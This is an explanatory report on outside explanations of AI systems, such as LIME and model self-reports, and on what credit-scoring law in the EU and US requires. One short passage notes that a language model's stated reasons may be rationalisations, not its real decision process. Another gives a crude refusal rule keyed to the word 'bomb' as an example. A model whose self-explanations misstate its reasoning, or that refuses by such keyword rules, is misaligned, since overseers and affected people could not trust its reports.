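# Explaining AI Systems from Outside: Whether It Meets Demands for Transparency, and How It Differs from Control

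## What is an external explanation, and what would it mean to constrain the system?

An external explanation of an AI system is an account of its behaviour produced by something that observes the system without altering it. The observer can be a person, a second program or a set of tests. People want such accounts because many AI models, from the statistical models that score loan applicants to the large language models behind chatbots, have too many internal parts for anyone to follow a decision from start to finish. Whether such an account is good enough depends a good deal on who is asking for it.

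Suppose a bank refuses someone a loan because a scoring model it bought from another firm gave the application a low score. Three people ask why. The applicant wants to know what counted against the application, and whether there is a mistake to correct or a decision to dispute. The bank's risk manager wants to know whether the model is sound enough to keep using, but may have trouble finding out because the seller has commercial reasons not to disclose how the model works. A researcher, who isn't interested in this particular loan, wants to know what computation produced the score and where else the model would go wrong. "Your debts are too high for your income" might be enough for the applicant, but it would be of little use to the bank and almost none to the researcher.

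### Transparency, explainability, interpretability

These three words appear in nearly every law, standard and paper on the subject, but people disagree about what they mean.

Transparency is the broadest term. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), defines it as the extent to which information about a system and its outputs is available to the people who interact with it. That document is part of a voluntary framework that NIST is now revising. Mittelstadt, in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, applies the term to how an organisation designed, tested and governs a system, rather than to the model itself. Computer scientists often use it much more narrowly. *Get Your Act Together* (Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer, 2023) compares the draft EU AI Act with technical research and finds that researchers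 treat transparency as a property of an algorithm, while lawyers treat it as a quality of the dealings between a system, its makers, its users and everyone else, and value it mainly as a means to accountability.

Broadly defined, a system is transparent when a given audience can get the information about it that they need for a given purpose. The same scoring model can therefore be transparent to a supervisor and opaque to an applicant. ISO/IEC's *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025), an international standard, takes a similar approach and catalogues items of information and their relevance to different stakeholders' objectives.

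"Explainability" and "interpretability" cause more confusion, because official publications give them opposite meanings. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper published by the Bank for International Settlements, defines explainability as the extent to which a human can be given the reason for a model's output, such as a recommendation to accept a credit application. It uses interpretability for the model's inner workings and how the model arrived at its output. NIST's framework reverses the terms, so that explainability concerns the system's mechanisms and answers "how", while interpretability concerns the meaning of the output and answers "why". *Managing explanations* acknowledges the conflict in a footnote. The OECD's *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)* uses explainability to mean that people affected by an outcome can understand how the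 system arrived at it, with enough information to challenge it.

The difference in vocabulary matters in practice. If a seller promises the bank an "explainable" model, it has promised a reason for each refusal in one vocabulary and an account of how the model works in the other. It is safer to specify which of these is wanted than to rely on either word.

### Simple models and outside observers

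A developer who expects the applicant's question can build an interpretable model, one simple enough that its structure serves as the explanation. The usual example is a small decision tree, where the applicant's file follows one branch after another and that path is the reason for the result. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, notes that the American credit-scoring company FICO cited interpretability as a motive for training its models with logistic regression, which adds up weighted factors.

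There is no fixed standard for how simple an explanation must be. Lipton argues that a deep enough tree or a long enough list of rules can be harder to grasp than a compact neural network. *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) mentions one case in which 41 rules were overwhelming and another in which a user patiently analysed 29,050.

The alternative is to leave the model complicated and use something else to explain it. Most such explanations are post-hoc, meaning they are computed after training, usually for a single output. Lipton compares them to the reasons people give for their own decisions. Listeners find those reasons informative even though they can't inspect the brain that made the decision, and the process that produced the reason may not be the one that produced the decision. An explanation read directly off a simple model is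 true to that model by construction, as Gyevnar and colleagues put it, whereas a post-hoc explanation is an inference and can be wrong. Researchers use "faithfulness" to mean how well an explanation reflects what produced the output.

### What the observer can see

External explanations differ most in what their makers can examine. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes the levels of access an auditor might have. We can classify explanations by the same levels if we add a category for the system's own statements.

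**Inputs and outputs.** With black-box access the observer can send the system inputs and see what comes back, and nothing else. A well-known method that needs no more than this is LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, which Ribeiro and colleagues describe. In the loan case an analyst would start from the refused application and generate many altered copies, with a slightly higher income here or one fewer credit card there. The analyst runs every copy through the bank's model, records the scores, gives more weight to the copies that lie closest to the original, and fits a small, readable model to the results. Formally, LIME chooses the explanation g that minimises

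L(f, g, Π) + Ω(g)

where f is the bank's model, Π measures how close each copy is to the original application, L measures how badly g imitates f in that neighbourhood, and Ω measures how complicated g is. The result might be a list of four factors with a weight on each. It describes the model near this one applicant and need not hold for anybody else. SHAP values, which divide a prediction among the input features, and counterfactual explanations, which identify a nearby application that would have succeeded, can also work from inputs and outputs.

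**Internal activity.** An observer with more access can read the model's weights (the numbers set in training), its activations (the values that pass through it on a particular input) and its gradients (how much the output would change if some number changed slightly). A saliency map, for instance, uses gradients to highlight the parts of an image that most influence a classification. Casper and colleagues call full access of this kind white-box, and they include the freedom to fine-tune the model, meaning to train it further. An auditor may fine-tune a model to bring out dormant abilities, but this produces a different model, so the auditor is no longer observing the original.

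A language model can give reasons in words, either in its chain of thought (the reasoning text it writes before an answer) or in reply to a later question. These statements come from the system itself, but they count as external explanations because the reader is outside the system and has to decide whether to believe them. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) distinguishes introspective explanations, which draw on the system's real decision process, from rationalisations by an observer who knows no more than any other observer would, and warns that an end-user may be unable to tell them apart.

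One way to judge such a statement is by whether it helps an outsider predict what the model will do on related inputs. *Self-CTRL* (2026) adopts this test and gives the example of a model that refuses a prompt if and only if it contains the word "bomb". This is a poor policy, but an accurate statement of it is a rather good explanation, because an overseer can work out from it where the model will refuse too much and where too little. The paper also proposes the test as a training objective, which would change the model, whereas scoring a statement does not.

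**Records.** The remaining evidence is outside the model, in its training data, source code, documentation, internal test results and deployment details. Casper and colleagues call this outside-the-box access. Mittelstadt adds the logs that a system must keep while it runs, because without them nobody can compute an explanation of a past decision. In the loan case, the useful records would be the figures the model received, the version in use that day, and whether staff overrode the score. These records could reveal that someone had mistyped the applicant's income, whereas an analysis of the model could show at most that income mattered.

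### Describing, changing and guaranteeing

Everything in that classification, fine-tuning and training apart, is a way to describe a system. Two other acts are easy to confuse with description.

Changing a system means making it behave differently. The seller might retrain the scoring model without one of its input features, or an engineer might steer a language model by altering its internal activity while it runs. Guaranteeing that a system stays within a limit means making some outputs impossible, or at least stopping them from taking effect. For example, some banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold against losses. A regulatory rule called the output floor sets a minimum for that figure, and it works whether or not anyone understands the models.

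A constraint is anything that rules out some of the behaviour a system could otherwise show, and it can sit inside the model or around it. If the bank's software sends every refusal to a human before it takes effect, the system can no longer refuse anyone on its own, even though the scoring model has not changed. Changing the model does not necessarily guarantee how it will behave, since a retrained model can still go wrong on an application unlike any in its training data.

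Description often leads to the other two. Ribeiro and colleagues report that people have used explanations to find and remove bad input features. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) goes further and argues that explanation should connect directly to control rather than stop at the post-hoc stage, so that an operator sees the system's reasoning as it acts, intervenes where necessary and feeds corrections back. The proposal is sensible enough, but the control comes from the operator's power to intervene, and without that power an operator with the same explanation could only watch.

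### Two meanings of "without constraining"

Advocates of external explanation often argue that its advantage is that it does not constrain the system. "Constrain the system" can mean two things, with very different consequences.

With an external explanation, the designer need not simplify the model to have it explained, which is the main attraction of post-hoc methods. Ribeiro and colleagues call the restriction to interpretable models "a constraint that results in less flexibility, accuracy, and usability". They argue that a separate explanation lets the developer use whatever model predicts best, give a statistician and a layperson different explanations of it, and replace the model later without teaching everyone a new way to read the results. Lipton also counts it as an advantage that an opaque model can be interpreted afterwards with no loss of predictive performance. Ten years later,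 *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (Zhu, Lu and Ding, 2026) presents much the same idea as a pattern in which software architects run a complex production model, maintain a simpler explanatory model beside it, and check the two against each other.

The appeal of external explanations depends on the assumption that simpler models are less accurate. *A Survey of Explainable AI in Deep Visual Modeling* (2023) praises post-hoc tools as practical but says it is hard to find any study that rigorously establishes this trade-off. Zhu and colleagues prefer an interpretable production model wherever one can meet both sets of requirements. Even Ribeiro and colleagues accept that some settings require exact explanations for legal or ethical reasons, and that a black box may be unacceptable there.

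The other meaning concerns the system's behaviour, which an external explanation does not change. The bank can compute a LIME explanation for every application, and the model will still refuse exactly the people it would have refused. If it treats some group of applicants unfairly, it will continue to do so. NIST notes more generally that a transparent system is not necessarily accurate, secure or fair, but that these qualities are hard to check in an opaque one.

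An explanation can change the behaviour of the people who read it. Lipton observes that borrowers who know how credit scores work can raise their own without becoming better able to repay, for example by asking for higher credit limits while spending no more than before. The scores may then become worse predictions, even though the model has not changed.

The two meanings also differ in practice. A bank that insists on a ten-branch decision tree constrains its designers. It also rules out some behaviour, since a small tree can express fewer rules than a large network. But nobody chose those limits with applicants in mind, and a branch may still reject everyone from a particular district. If a bank instead runs a large neural network and sends every refusal to a human, it limits what the system can do while leaving its designers free.

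When a seller offers explanations "without constraining the model", the bank's data scientists may take this as good news about accuracy, while the applicant might fairly reply that the model needs constraining. Whether a description that changes nothing can satisfy people who ask for transparency depends on whether they want to know something about the system or want it to behave differently. The first question is what the applicant can demand.

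## What must a person affected by an AI decision be told?

In both the European Union and the United States, people turned down by a scoring model can demand an explanation. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives them this right, and the EU AI Act adds a second one. US law requires lenders to give specific reasons whenever they refuse credit.

How useful these rights are to an applicant depends on whether the explanation must describe the model accurately and whether anyone must change the model as a result. The GDPR and the US rules require an accurate explanation, and the AI Act probably does too. None of the duties to explain requires a change to the model, although US regulators once came close to saying that one does.

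### A phone contract for 10 euros a month

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, is now the main European authority on what an explanation of an automated decision must contain. The case arose when a mobile phone operator refused to enter into or extend a contract costing 10 euros a month with a customer known in the proceedings as CK. The operator refused because an automated assessment by the scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated CK as not creditworthy enough.

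CK first went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to disclose meaningful information about the logic of its assessment. The company challenged the order, arguing that a trade secret excused it from telling CK more than it already had. It had given CK a score and said that certain socio-demographic data had been "given equal weighting". In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court found this insufficient, because CK could not tell how the company had arrived at the score. The company still disclosed nothing more, and the City Council of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, refused to act because it thought the company had done enough. CK then sued in the Administrative Court in Vienna.

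An applicant can be told truthfully that a system weighs every factor equally and still learn almost nothing about the decision. Suppose a company scores each applicant from 0 to 100 on age, sex and address, averages the three scores, and rejects anyone below 50. An applicant who scores 80 for age, 60 for sex and 4 for address averages 48 and is rejected. The low address score caused the rejection even though the three factors have equal weight, but the applicant can't know that without seeing the scores.

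The Vienna court appointed an expert to say what the company had to hand over. The expert's minimum list had four items:

- the personal data that went into each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value CK received on each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value (whether everyone in their thirties counts alike, for example)

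CK could use these to recompute the score. The company would also have to supply a list of scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and six months after CK's, so that CK could check that it had used this calculation.

The Vienna court wanted such a check because it saw clear indications that the information CK had received was factually wrong. The score and other details that the company sent to CK showed very good credit standing, while the profiling had treated CK as unable to afford 10 euros a month. The court reasoned that the right of access would be useless if applicants could not verify what they were told, since any company could supply incorrect information. It referred the matter to the Court of Justice.

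### What the explanation has to contain

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, the provision at issue, entitles people subject to automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court compared the language versions of this phrase. It found that some stress the information's usefulness or relevance and others its importance, while the English and German words can mean either intelligible or valuable. The Court treated these meanings as complementary, so the information must be both understandable and valuable.

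The Court then considered the purpose of the right. Article 22(3) of the GDPR lets people express their point of view on an automated decision and contest it, which they can hardly do without understanding the reasons for it. The Court concluded that Article 15(1)(h) gives "a genuine right to an explanation". The controller (the organisation that decides why and how to use the personal data) must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to those data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand.

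Under this standard, a controller can't comply just by sending the applicant a complex formula or a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. It also can't claim that the system is too complicated to explain. At a minimum, the applicant must be able to understand which personal data the system used.

In its ruling, the Court did not go through the expert's list item by item. It objected to the "mere communication" of a formula, so a formula accompanied by a plain explanation could still be acceptable, but CK is not automatically entitled to the full algorithm. CK can get the personal data more easily, because the opening words of Article 15(1) give everyone access to their own data so that they can check it.

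The Court also suggested that, for profiling of this kind, the Vienna court could find it sufficient for the company to tell CK the extent to which different personal data would have led to a different result. In the invented example, the company might say that an address worth 10 points instead of 4 would have raised the average to 50 and secured the contract. CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, a commentary from a Swiss centre for banking law, describes this as a good method and links it to earlier academic work on counterfactual explanations.

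The company can test a "what if" statement by running the altered data through its model, and the statement reveals little of the formula. Applicants can also use it, at least when they can correct or change the relevant fact. But an accurate statement can still leave a lot out. Someone who hears only about the address doesn't learn how age and sex affected the result, or why the address scored so badly. Since the Court also wants applicants to understand which data the system used, a company that offers only a single "what if" is taking a risk. The Court said only that the Vienna court "could" accept this kind of information, and did not approve it for every automated decision.

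### Does the explanation have to be true?

Under the GDPR, the explanation must describe the calculation actually used to reach the decision. The Court's formal ruling includes the words "actually applied", so a clear account of a different calculation would not comply.

The Court said that if the apparent mismatch in CK's case arose because CK had never received the profile the company prepared for the phone operator, the company had to give CK access to that profile. If the two results really differed, the company had to explain the difference, including how it had reached the result that led to the refusal.

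It is less clear whether CK could check the explanation. The Vienna court had asked whether information is meaningful only if the recipient can tell from it whether it is accurate. The Court of Justice answered that question together with two others and did not adopt the test. CK therefore has a right to a true explanation, but no express right to everything needed to verify it. This is a serious gap for an individual, since a false explanation may look as plausible as a true one.

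The Court did not discuss post-hoc approximations such as LIME, but its wording implies that controllers who send one must be fairly sure it reflects what the model did with the affected person's data. This is because the GDPR duty concerns the calculation that took place.

### Who decides what is a trade secret?

The company's main defence throughout was secrecy. Austrian law supported it, because the national data protection statute generally excluded access that would compromise a business or trade secret.

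The Court held that EU law precludes such a rule. The GDPR recognises trade secrets as an interest to weigh against the right of access, but the weighing must be done case by case, and a member state can't fix the outcome in advance. If the company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it can't do the weighing itself but must give the information to the supervisory authority or the court, which decides how much the applicant may see. Disclosure can be full or partial, but trade secret concerns should not lead to a refusal to provide any information at all.

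The same procedure applies to other people's personal data. The expert's list of scores from the surrounding twelve months would have been CK's best means of verification, but it concerned other customers. A judge could compare those scores with the company's account without passing them on to CK.

This seems a reasonable compromise, and it partly fills the gap left by having no right to verify. An official can see the formula while the applicant gets a readable explanation. It works only if somebody brings a dispute and the official has the skill to judge the material, and auditing explanations has its own difficulties. CK's dispute over a phone contract had already reached the courts by 2019, and the Court of Justice ruled in February 2025, which is longer than most people would persist.

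### Does the GDPR require a change to the model?

An explanation under Article 15 can reveal errors in the applicant's data, which the applicant can then have corrected. The company would have to run the same model on the corrected data. Article 15 does not oblige it to change the model, even if the explanation shows that the address counts for more than most people would think fair.

Article 22 goes further, but it mainly regulates how organisations use automated decisions. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by national or EU law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation relying on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view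 and contest the decision. Like the human review of refusals in the loan example, these safeguards constrain how the model is used without changing the model itself.

One part of Article 22 can affect a model's design. It bars automated decisions based on special categories of data, such as health or ethnic origin, unless suitable safeguards are in place and either the person has consented or a substantial public interest justifies the use. A company whose model uses such data without meeting these conditions would have to remove that data. But this duty applies whether or not anyone asks for an explanation.

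Article 22 also affects who has to answer the applicant. In its *SCHUFA Holding* judgment of December 2023, the Court held that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if the business that receives it draws strongly on it. CK could therefore pursue the scoring company as well as the phone operator. If a human at the operator had weighed the score against other evidence and reached an independent view, CK would have found it much harder to invoke the GDPR right.

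### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act addresses decisions of that last kind. It applies when a deployer (an organisation that uses an AI system professionally) bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems, even if the decision is not fully automated. These systems are listed in Annex III of the Act and include those that assess individuals' creditworthiness or select job applicants. Article 86 excludes the listed systems that serve as safety components of critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal effects on the person or affect them to a similar degree, in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

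The deployer owes the explanation, even if another company built the system. In the earlier loan example, the applicant would ask the bank, not the firm that sold it the model. The explanation must be clear and meaningful, and it must contain two elements.

The deployer must describe the role that the AI system played in the decision-making procedure. For example, it might tell a loan applicant that "our software rejects every application with a score below 50" or that "a loan officer considered your score alongside your bank statements". Applicants who know which of these happened know whether to object to the score or to the officer's judgement.

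The deployer must also give the main elements of the decision it took. The decision covers more than the model's output, so if the loan officer refused the application because of an undeclared debt that was not among the model's inputs, the explanation must include the debt. It is less certain how much a bank must explain about the score itself when the score decided the outcome. An answer such as "the main element was your low score" would satisfy a very literal reading, but the applicant would know only about as much as CK did at the start. That reading is hard to defend because, under a recital to the Act, which guides interpretation without creating duties, the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights.

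Article 86 does not contain the word "accurate" or any equivalent of "actually applied". But a false explanation could hardly be meaningful, and CDBF suggests that the *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling may help to determine how far Article 86 extends. If courts use the ruling that way, explanations under Article 86 will have to be true. The bank will then have to rely heavily on the seller, which must give it information under Article 13 of the Act.

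Article 86 does not require anyone to change the model. Other duties in the Act, including those on data quality and human oversight, affect how providers design high-risk systems, but they apply regardless of what any explanation reveals.

The Article 86 right also applies only to the extent that EU law does not already provide the same right elsewhere, and other EU or national law can create exceptions to it. It adds little where the GDPR already gives an applicant a full explanation of an automated decision. It will probably be most useful when a human made the final decision using a high-risk system's output. It is unclear from the text whether an applicant who can demand an explanation from the scoring company under the GDPR can still demand one from the bank under Article 86.

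A refused borrower probably can't make much use of the Article 86 right to an explanation before 2 December 2027, because the right depends on a system's high-risk status and the high-risk rules for Annex III systems don't apply until then. Those rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and many guides still give that date, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. It also moved the date for AI systems built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as machinery and medical devices, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. That change doesn't affect Article 86, which covers only Annex III systems.

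### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American law is older and narrower. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) forbids discrimination in lending, and since amendments in 1976 it has required creditors to give applicants specific reasons for an "adverse action". That includes refusing an application, closing an account, worsening its terms or declining to raise a credit limit. The creditor must either send the reasons in writing or tell the applicant how to get them. The duty applies whether a person or a model made the decision, so it doesn't matter whether the decision was "solely" automated.

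Regulation B, which implements the statute, contains more detailed rules. *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), a circular that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau later withdrew, sets out the main ones. The creditor's stated reasons must be specific and include the principal ones. It can't just cite its internal policies or say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. If the regulation's sample form doesn't list the real reason, the creditor can't tick the closest one instead.

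In its official commentary on the regulation, the CFPB says the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". This is the most explicit truth requirement in the three laws. A creditor must disclose a factor even when the applicant will not see how it relates to creditworthiness. The commentary's example is the age of a car.

The commentary requires less in another respect. A creditor need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can write only "age of automobile", without saying whether the car was too old or too new, or what age would have been acceptable. An applicant in the EU might be able to learn the acceptable age under the *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling. Applicants can learn from the American notice where to look for a mistake, but perhaps not what to do next.

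There is also some freedom in choosing which reasons to list. No number is mandatory, but according to the commentary, listing more than four is unlikely to help. For scoring systems, the commentary allows several methods. One is to list the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for people who only just passed. Another uses the average for all applicants.

The two methods can rank the same factors differently. Suppose an applicant gets 20 points for existing debts and 15 for length of credit history. People who just passed average 30 and 27, so the applicant falls short by 10 and 12, and credit history is listed first. Applicants as a whole average 38 and 28, which makes the shortfalls 18 and 13 and puts debts first. The model scored both factors, so both reasons are accurate, but their order depends on which comparison the lender chose. When a model has hundreds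 of inputs, that choice can also determine which factors are listed.

### Could the duty to give reasons rule out a model?

In the 2022 circular, the CFPB concluded that a creditor may not use a complex algorithm if doing so prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons. A creditor's failure to understand its own methods was no defence. In an endnote, the CFPB described post-hoc explanations as approximations of a model. Creditors who used them had to be able to validate their accuracy, which the CFPB warned might be impossible with less interpretable models.

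This comes closer to requiring a different model than anything else regulators have said about these three duties. But it limits only which models a lender may use, not what those models may decide. A lender could comply by replacing a neural network with a simple scorecard that refuses exactly the same people.

Approximations caused a practical problem. JD Supra's *CFS Bites of the Month*, a review of developments in 2025, reports that CFPB examiners found car lenders using scoring models with more than a thousand input variables. The lenders were sending customers reasons without having validated that their processes for selecting those reasons produced accurate results.

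A notice in the Federal Register (2025), the US government's official journal, withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. These included the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2023), which dealt with lenders who use AI and rely on the sample forms' checklists of reasons. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*, updated in April 2026, still listed both as withdrawn.

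The CFPB gave only general reasons for withdrawing the circulars. It wanted to keep only guidance that was necessary and reduced compliance burdens, and it was cutting back enforcement. It also saw no reason for anyone to have relied on non-binding documents. It did not say that either circular had misread the law, and it described the withdrawals as "not necessarily final".

The CFPB may have issued a replacement. *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026), a column in a mortgage trade publication, reports that the CFPB issued Circular 2026-03, with much the same message, on 5 May 2026. Liput runs a company that sells risk-management tools to lenders. The CFPB's *Recent updates* page did not list such a circular in early December 2026, but that page consists mostly of press releases and reports and may omit circulars. The reported content is so close to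 that of Circular 2022-03 that the column may have confused the two. Until an official copy turns up, it would be unwise to cite the new circular as law or guidance.

Whether a circular is in force makes little difference to what lenders must do, because circulars only interpret the law. The statute and Regulation B still require specific reasons, with no exception for complicated models, and the commentary still required accurate ones in August 2026. A lender that can't produce accurate reasons therefore breaks the rules. The likelihood that the CFPB will pursue a violation has changed, but state attorneys general and other federal regulators keep their own powers, and applicants can sue under the statute.

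A separate reform has reduced the pressure on lenders to change a model once the reasons for its decisions are known. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* describes amendments, effective 21 July 2026, that removed the regulation's "effects test". Under that test, a neutral-looking factor could be unlawful if it disadvantaged a protected group more than others. According to the National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, such a factor is now a problem under Regulation B only if someone designed or applied it as a proxy, intending to favour or disadvantage people because of a protected characteristic. Neither law firm's summary lists the duty to give reasons among the core changes. An applicant can therefore still learn that the length of time at an address counted against the application, but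 has a weaker basis in federal lending rules for demanding that the lender stop using it.

The lender bears all these US duties, even if it bought its model from someone else. Liput advises lenders to question sellers about explainability before buying a model, and to document how they turn its outputs into reasons for customers. If the seller in the loan example won't disclose which factors the model scored, the bank has no reasons it can lawfully give in the refusal letter.

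## What do business buyers and financial supervisors want to see?

A bank that buys a scoring model may have to justify it to a financial supervisor, the bank's own risk manager and the applicant. The supervisor and the risk manager depend on what the seller is willing to hand over.

Buyers and supervisors ask for four things: explanations of particular outputs, documents about the system, records of what it did, and promises about what it will do. All four are called transparency. Laws and contracts contain a great deal about documents, records and promises, but little about explanations of outputs, which are what LIME, SHAP and similar methods produce.

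### What the seller must disclose under Article 13

In the EU, Article 13 of the AI Act sets out what a provider (here, the seller) must tell a deployer (the bank) about a high-risk system. The article has three paragraphs in the version on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, which includes the July 2026 amendments.

The first duty requires providers to design the system so that its operation is transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately.

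The second requires instructions for use that are "concise, complete, correct and clear" and that deployers can understand. "Correct" is an explicit truth requirement, which Article 86 lacks. A seller that misdescribes its model breaches Article 13 even if the bank finds the description helpful. It is hard for instructions to be both concise and complete, particularly for a model with a thousand inputs, and the article doesn't specify which takes priority.

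The third paragraph lists what the instructions must contain. Some items are compulsory for every high-risk system:

- the provider's identity and contact details
- the system's intended purpose
- the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider tested and the deployer can expect, with any known circumstances that might reduce them
- known or foreseeable circumstances in which using the system, or misusing it in a foreseeable way, could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights
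- the human oversight measures, including technical aids to interpreting the output
- the computing resources, expected lifetime and maintenance the system needs

The instructions must also describe any changes to the system that the provider had planned by the time of its initial conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. The instructions for a credit-scoring model might include its error rate on past loans and a warning that it is less accurate for people with short credit histories.

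Other items are conditional. "Where applicable", the instructions must cover the system's technical capabilities for providing information that helps explain its output, and information that helps deployers interpret that output. "When appropriate", they must cover the system's performance for specific groups of people, and specifications for the input data or relevant facts about the training and test data. "Where relevant", they must describe how deployers can collect, store and interpret the logs.

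### What "where applicable" leaves open

The items most useful for explaining a refusal are therefore among the conditional ones, and Article 13 has no rule on who decides when they apply. On a lenient reading, a seller has to describe its system's explanation features only if there are any, so a seller whose model produces only a score could leave that part of the instructions blank. On a stricter reading, the item applies whenever the deployer will have to explain outputs, as a bank does when it refuses credit.

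The wording favours the lenient reading, because the seller of a system with no such capabilities has nothing to describe. But the design duty in the first paragraph of Article 13 is not qualified by "where applicable", so a model whose output the bank cannot interpret would not comply, however thorough its instructions were.

Another gap arises because the first paragraph ties the required degree of transparency to the duties in one part of the Act, which covers matters such as operating and overseeing the system. The applicant's right to an explanation under Article 86 is in a different part, among the remedies. A seller could therefore argue that it met its duty by giving the bank enough information to run the model properly, even if that isn't enough to explain a refusal. A court might well answer that a bank can't use a credit model "appropriately" without being able to explain its refusals.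 Still, a cautious bank would specify the information it needs in the purchase contract.

Article 13 does not require the seller to explain individual decisions. The instructions come with the product, before anyone has applied for a loan, so they can at most offer a method for explaining decisions later. The appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information*, a guide for engineers, treats explainability techniques as a way to meet the design duty and to supply the information needed to explain an output. That is reasonable, but a seller that only bundles LIME with its model leaves the bank to work out how far to trust LIME's explanations.

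To deal with this, *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) proposes accompanying the output of a standard explanation method with an explanation card, which states in plain words what the reader can and can't conclude from it. In the paper's example, a model trained on German credit data refuses an applicant who has no savings, and the explanation advises saving 100 Deutschmarks before reapplying. According to the card, the advice also holds for larger sums, as long as the applicant doesn't open a checking account. Housing and other loans make no difference, but a new job or more dependants might change the decision.

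With the card, the provider takes responsibility for stating the limits of the explanation, which the applicant would otherwise have to guess. Günther and colleagues argue that such cards could help put parts of the AI Act into practice. Their example is favourable, though, because the model is a decision tree and its maker can read off exactly where the advice stops being valid. The seller of a large neural network would probably find it much harder to give the same assurances.

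### Bank rules that require understanding without naming it

Banks had to justify their models long before the AI Act. Supervisors use the term "model risk" for the danger that a model is wrong or that people misuse it, and some publish guidelines on managing it. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues compared the guidelines of Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the UK and the United States as they stood in September 2025. Canada's guideline was still a draft then, and the main US document dated from 2011.

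Only a couple of these guidelines mention explainability. Many of their ordinary requirements are nonetheless hard to meet without it:

- Boards and senior managers must understand the models well enough to challenge them.
- Developers must document a model's theory, assumptions, logic and limitations.
- Validators who did not build the model must judge whether it is conceptually sound. The Canadian draft also expected them to ensure that the relevant people could understand it.
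- Under the 2011 US guidance, business units should be able to question a model's assumptions when its outputs don't seem to make sense.

The requirement of conceptual soundness is the hardest to meet. A validator can measure how accurately a neural network predicts defaults without understanding how it works. But conceptual soundness also requires that the predictions be accurate for good reasons, because a model that is accurate for bad reasons may fail when conditions change. Even if the seller fully documents the network's design and training, the validator may be unable to explain why applicants with three credit cards score better than those with two.

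Rules on the models that banks use to calculate their capital go further and require results to be "plausible and intuitive". As Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report, Dutch authorities have pointed out that AI models sometimes produce unintuitive results that turn out to be better estimates than those of traditional models. An explanation can alert a supervisor to a strange relationship between inputs and outputs, but the supervisor needs other evidence to decide whether that relationship is real or a mistake.

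Supervisors also expect banks to rate how risky each model is and to apply the rules more intensively to the riskier ones. Complexity raises the rating, so the models that are hardest to explain face the strongest demands for explanation. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues find this somewhat ironic, though a bank has most reason to look closely at the models it understands least. Some useful models can't comply with these demands.

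They suggest a limited exception to the explainability standard. A developer would first have to justify choosing a complex model by comparing it with simpler ones in a range of scenarios. If the complex model were clearly and significantly better, and fell only a little short of the standard, the supervisor could allow it with extra safeguards. These might include frequent tests of whether its outputs remain consistent, continuous monitoring, human oversight and a plan for withdrawing the model quickly. For capital calculations, they would also restrict where banks could use such models and how low the resulting figures could go.

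The International Association of Insurance Supervisors gave similar guidance in July 2025, which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues summarise. An insurer could allow a complex system only if it is used with tools such as LIME or SHAP. If the risks are high or the tools inadequate, it could consider a simpler model. If it can't make the system as explainable as it wants, it should consider guardrails and human oversight.

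Under both proposals, supervisors would accept controls in place of some of the explanation. This seems sensible for the safety of the bank or insurer, but it doesn't help the refused applicant, who has the same legal right to reasons however carefully the bank monitors its model.

### Models that the bank did not build

Banks generally have to meet model-risk rules even for models they buy from sellers who keep the workings secret. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, half of the respondents said they only partly understood the AI technologies they used, because of third-party models. The true proportion may be higher, since firms were assessing themselves and have little reason to exaggerate their ignorance to a regulator.

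The guidelines differ on this problem. The 2011 US guidance let banks adjust their validation work and rely more on sensitivity analysis and benchmarking. Under the Japanese guidelines, validation may have to rest on the best available information. Under the United Arab Emirates' standards, however, a bank must not consider a third-party model fit for purpose unless it fully understands the model.

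Sensitivity analysis and benchmarking need only the model's inputs and outputs. In the loan example, the risk manager could raise the stated income in a thousand old applications by 10% and see how many scores fell. Some drops might have a harmless explanation, but a large number would suggest a problem. For benchmarking, the risk manager could score the same applications with a simple in-house scorecard and study the ones where the two models disagree most. Neither method would reveal that the seller had trained its model on loans from a single region or recorded some repayments incorrectly.

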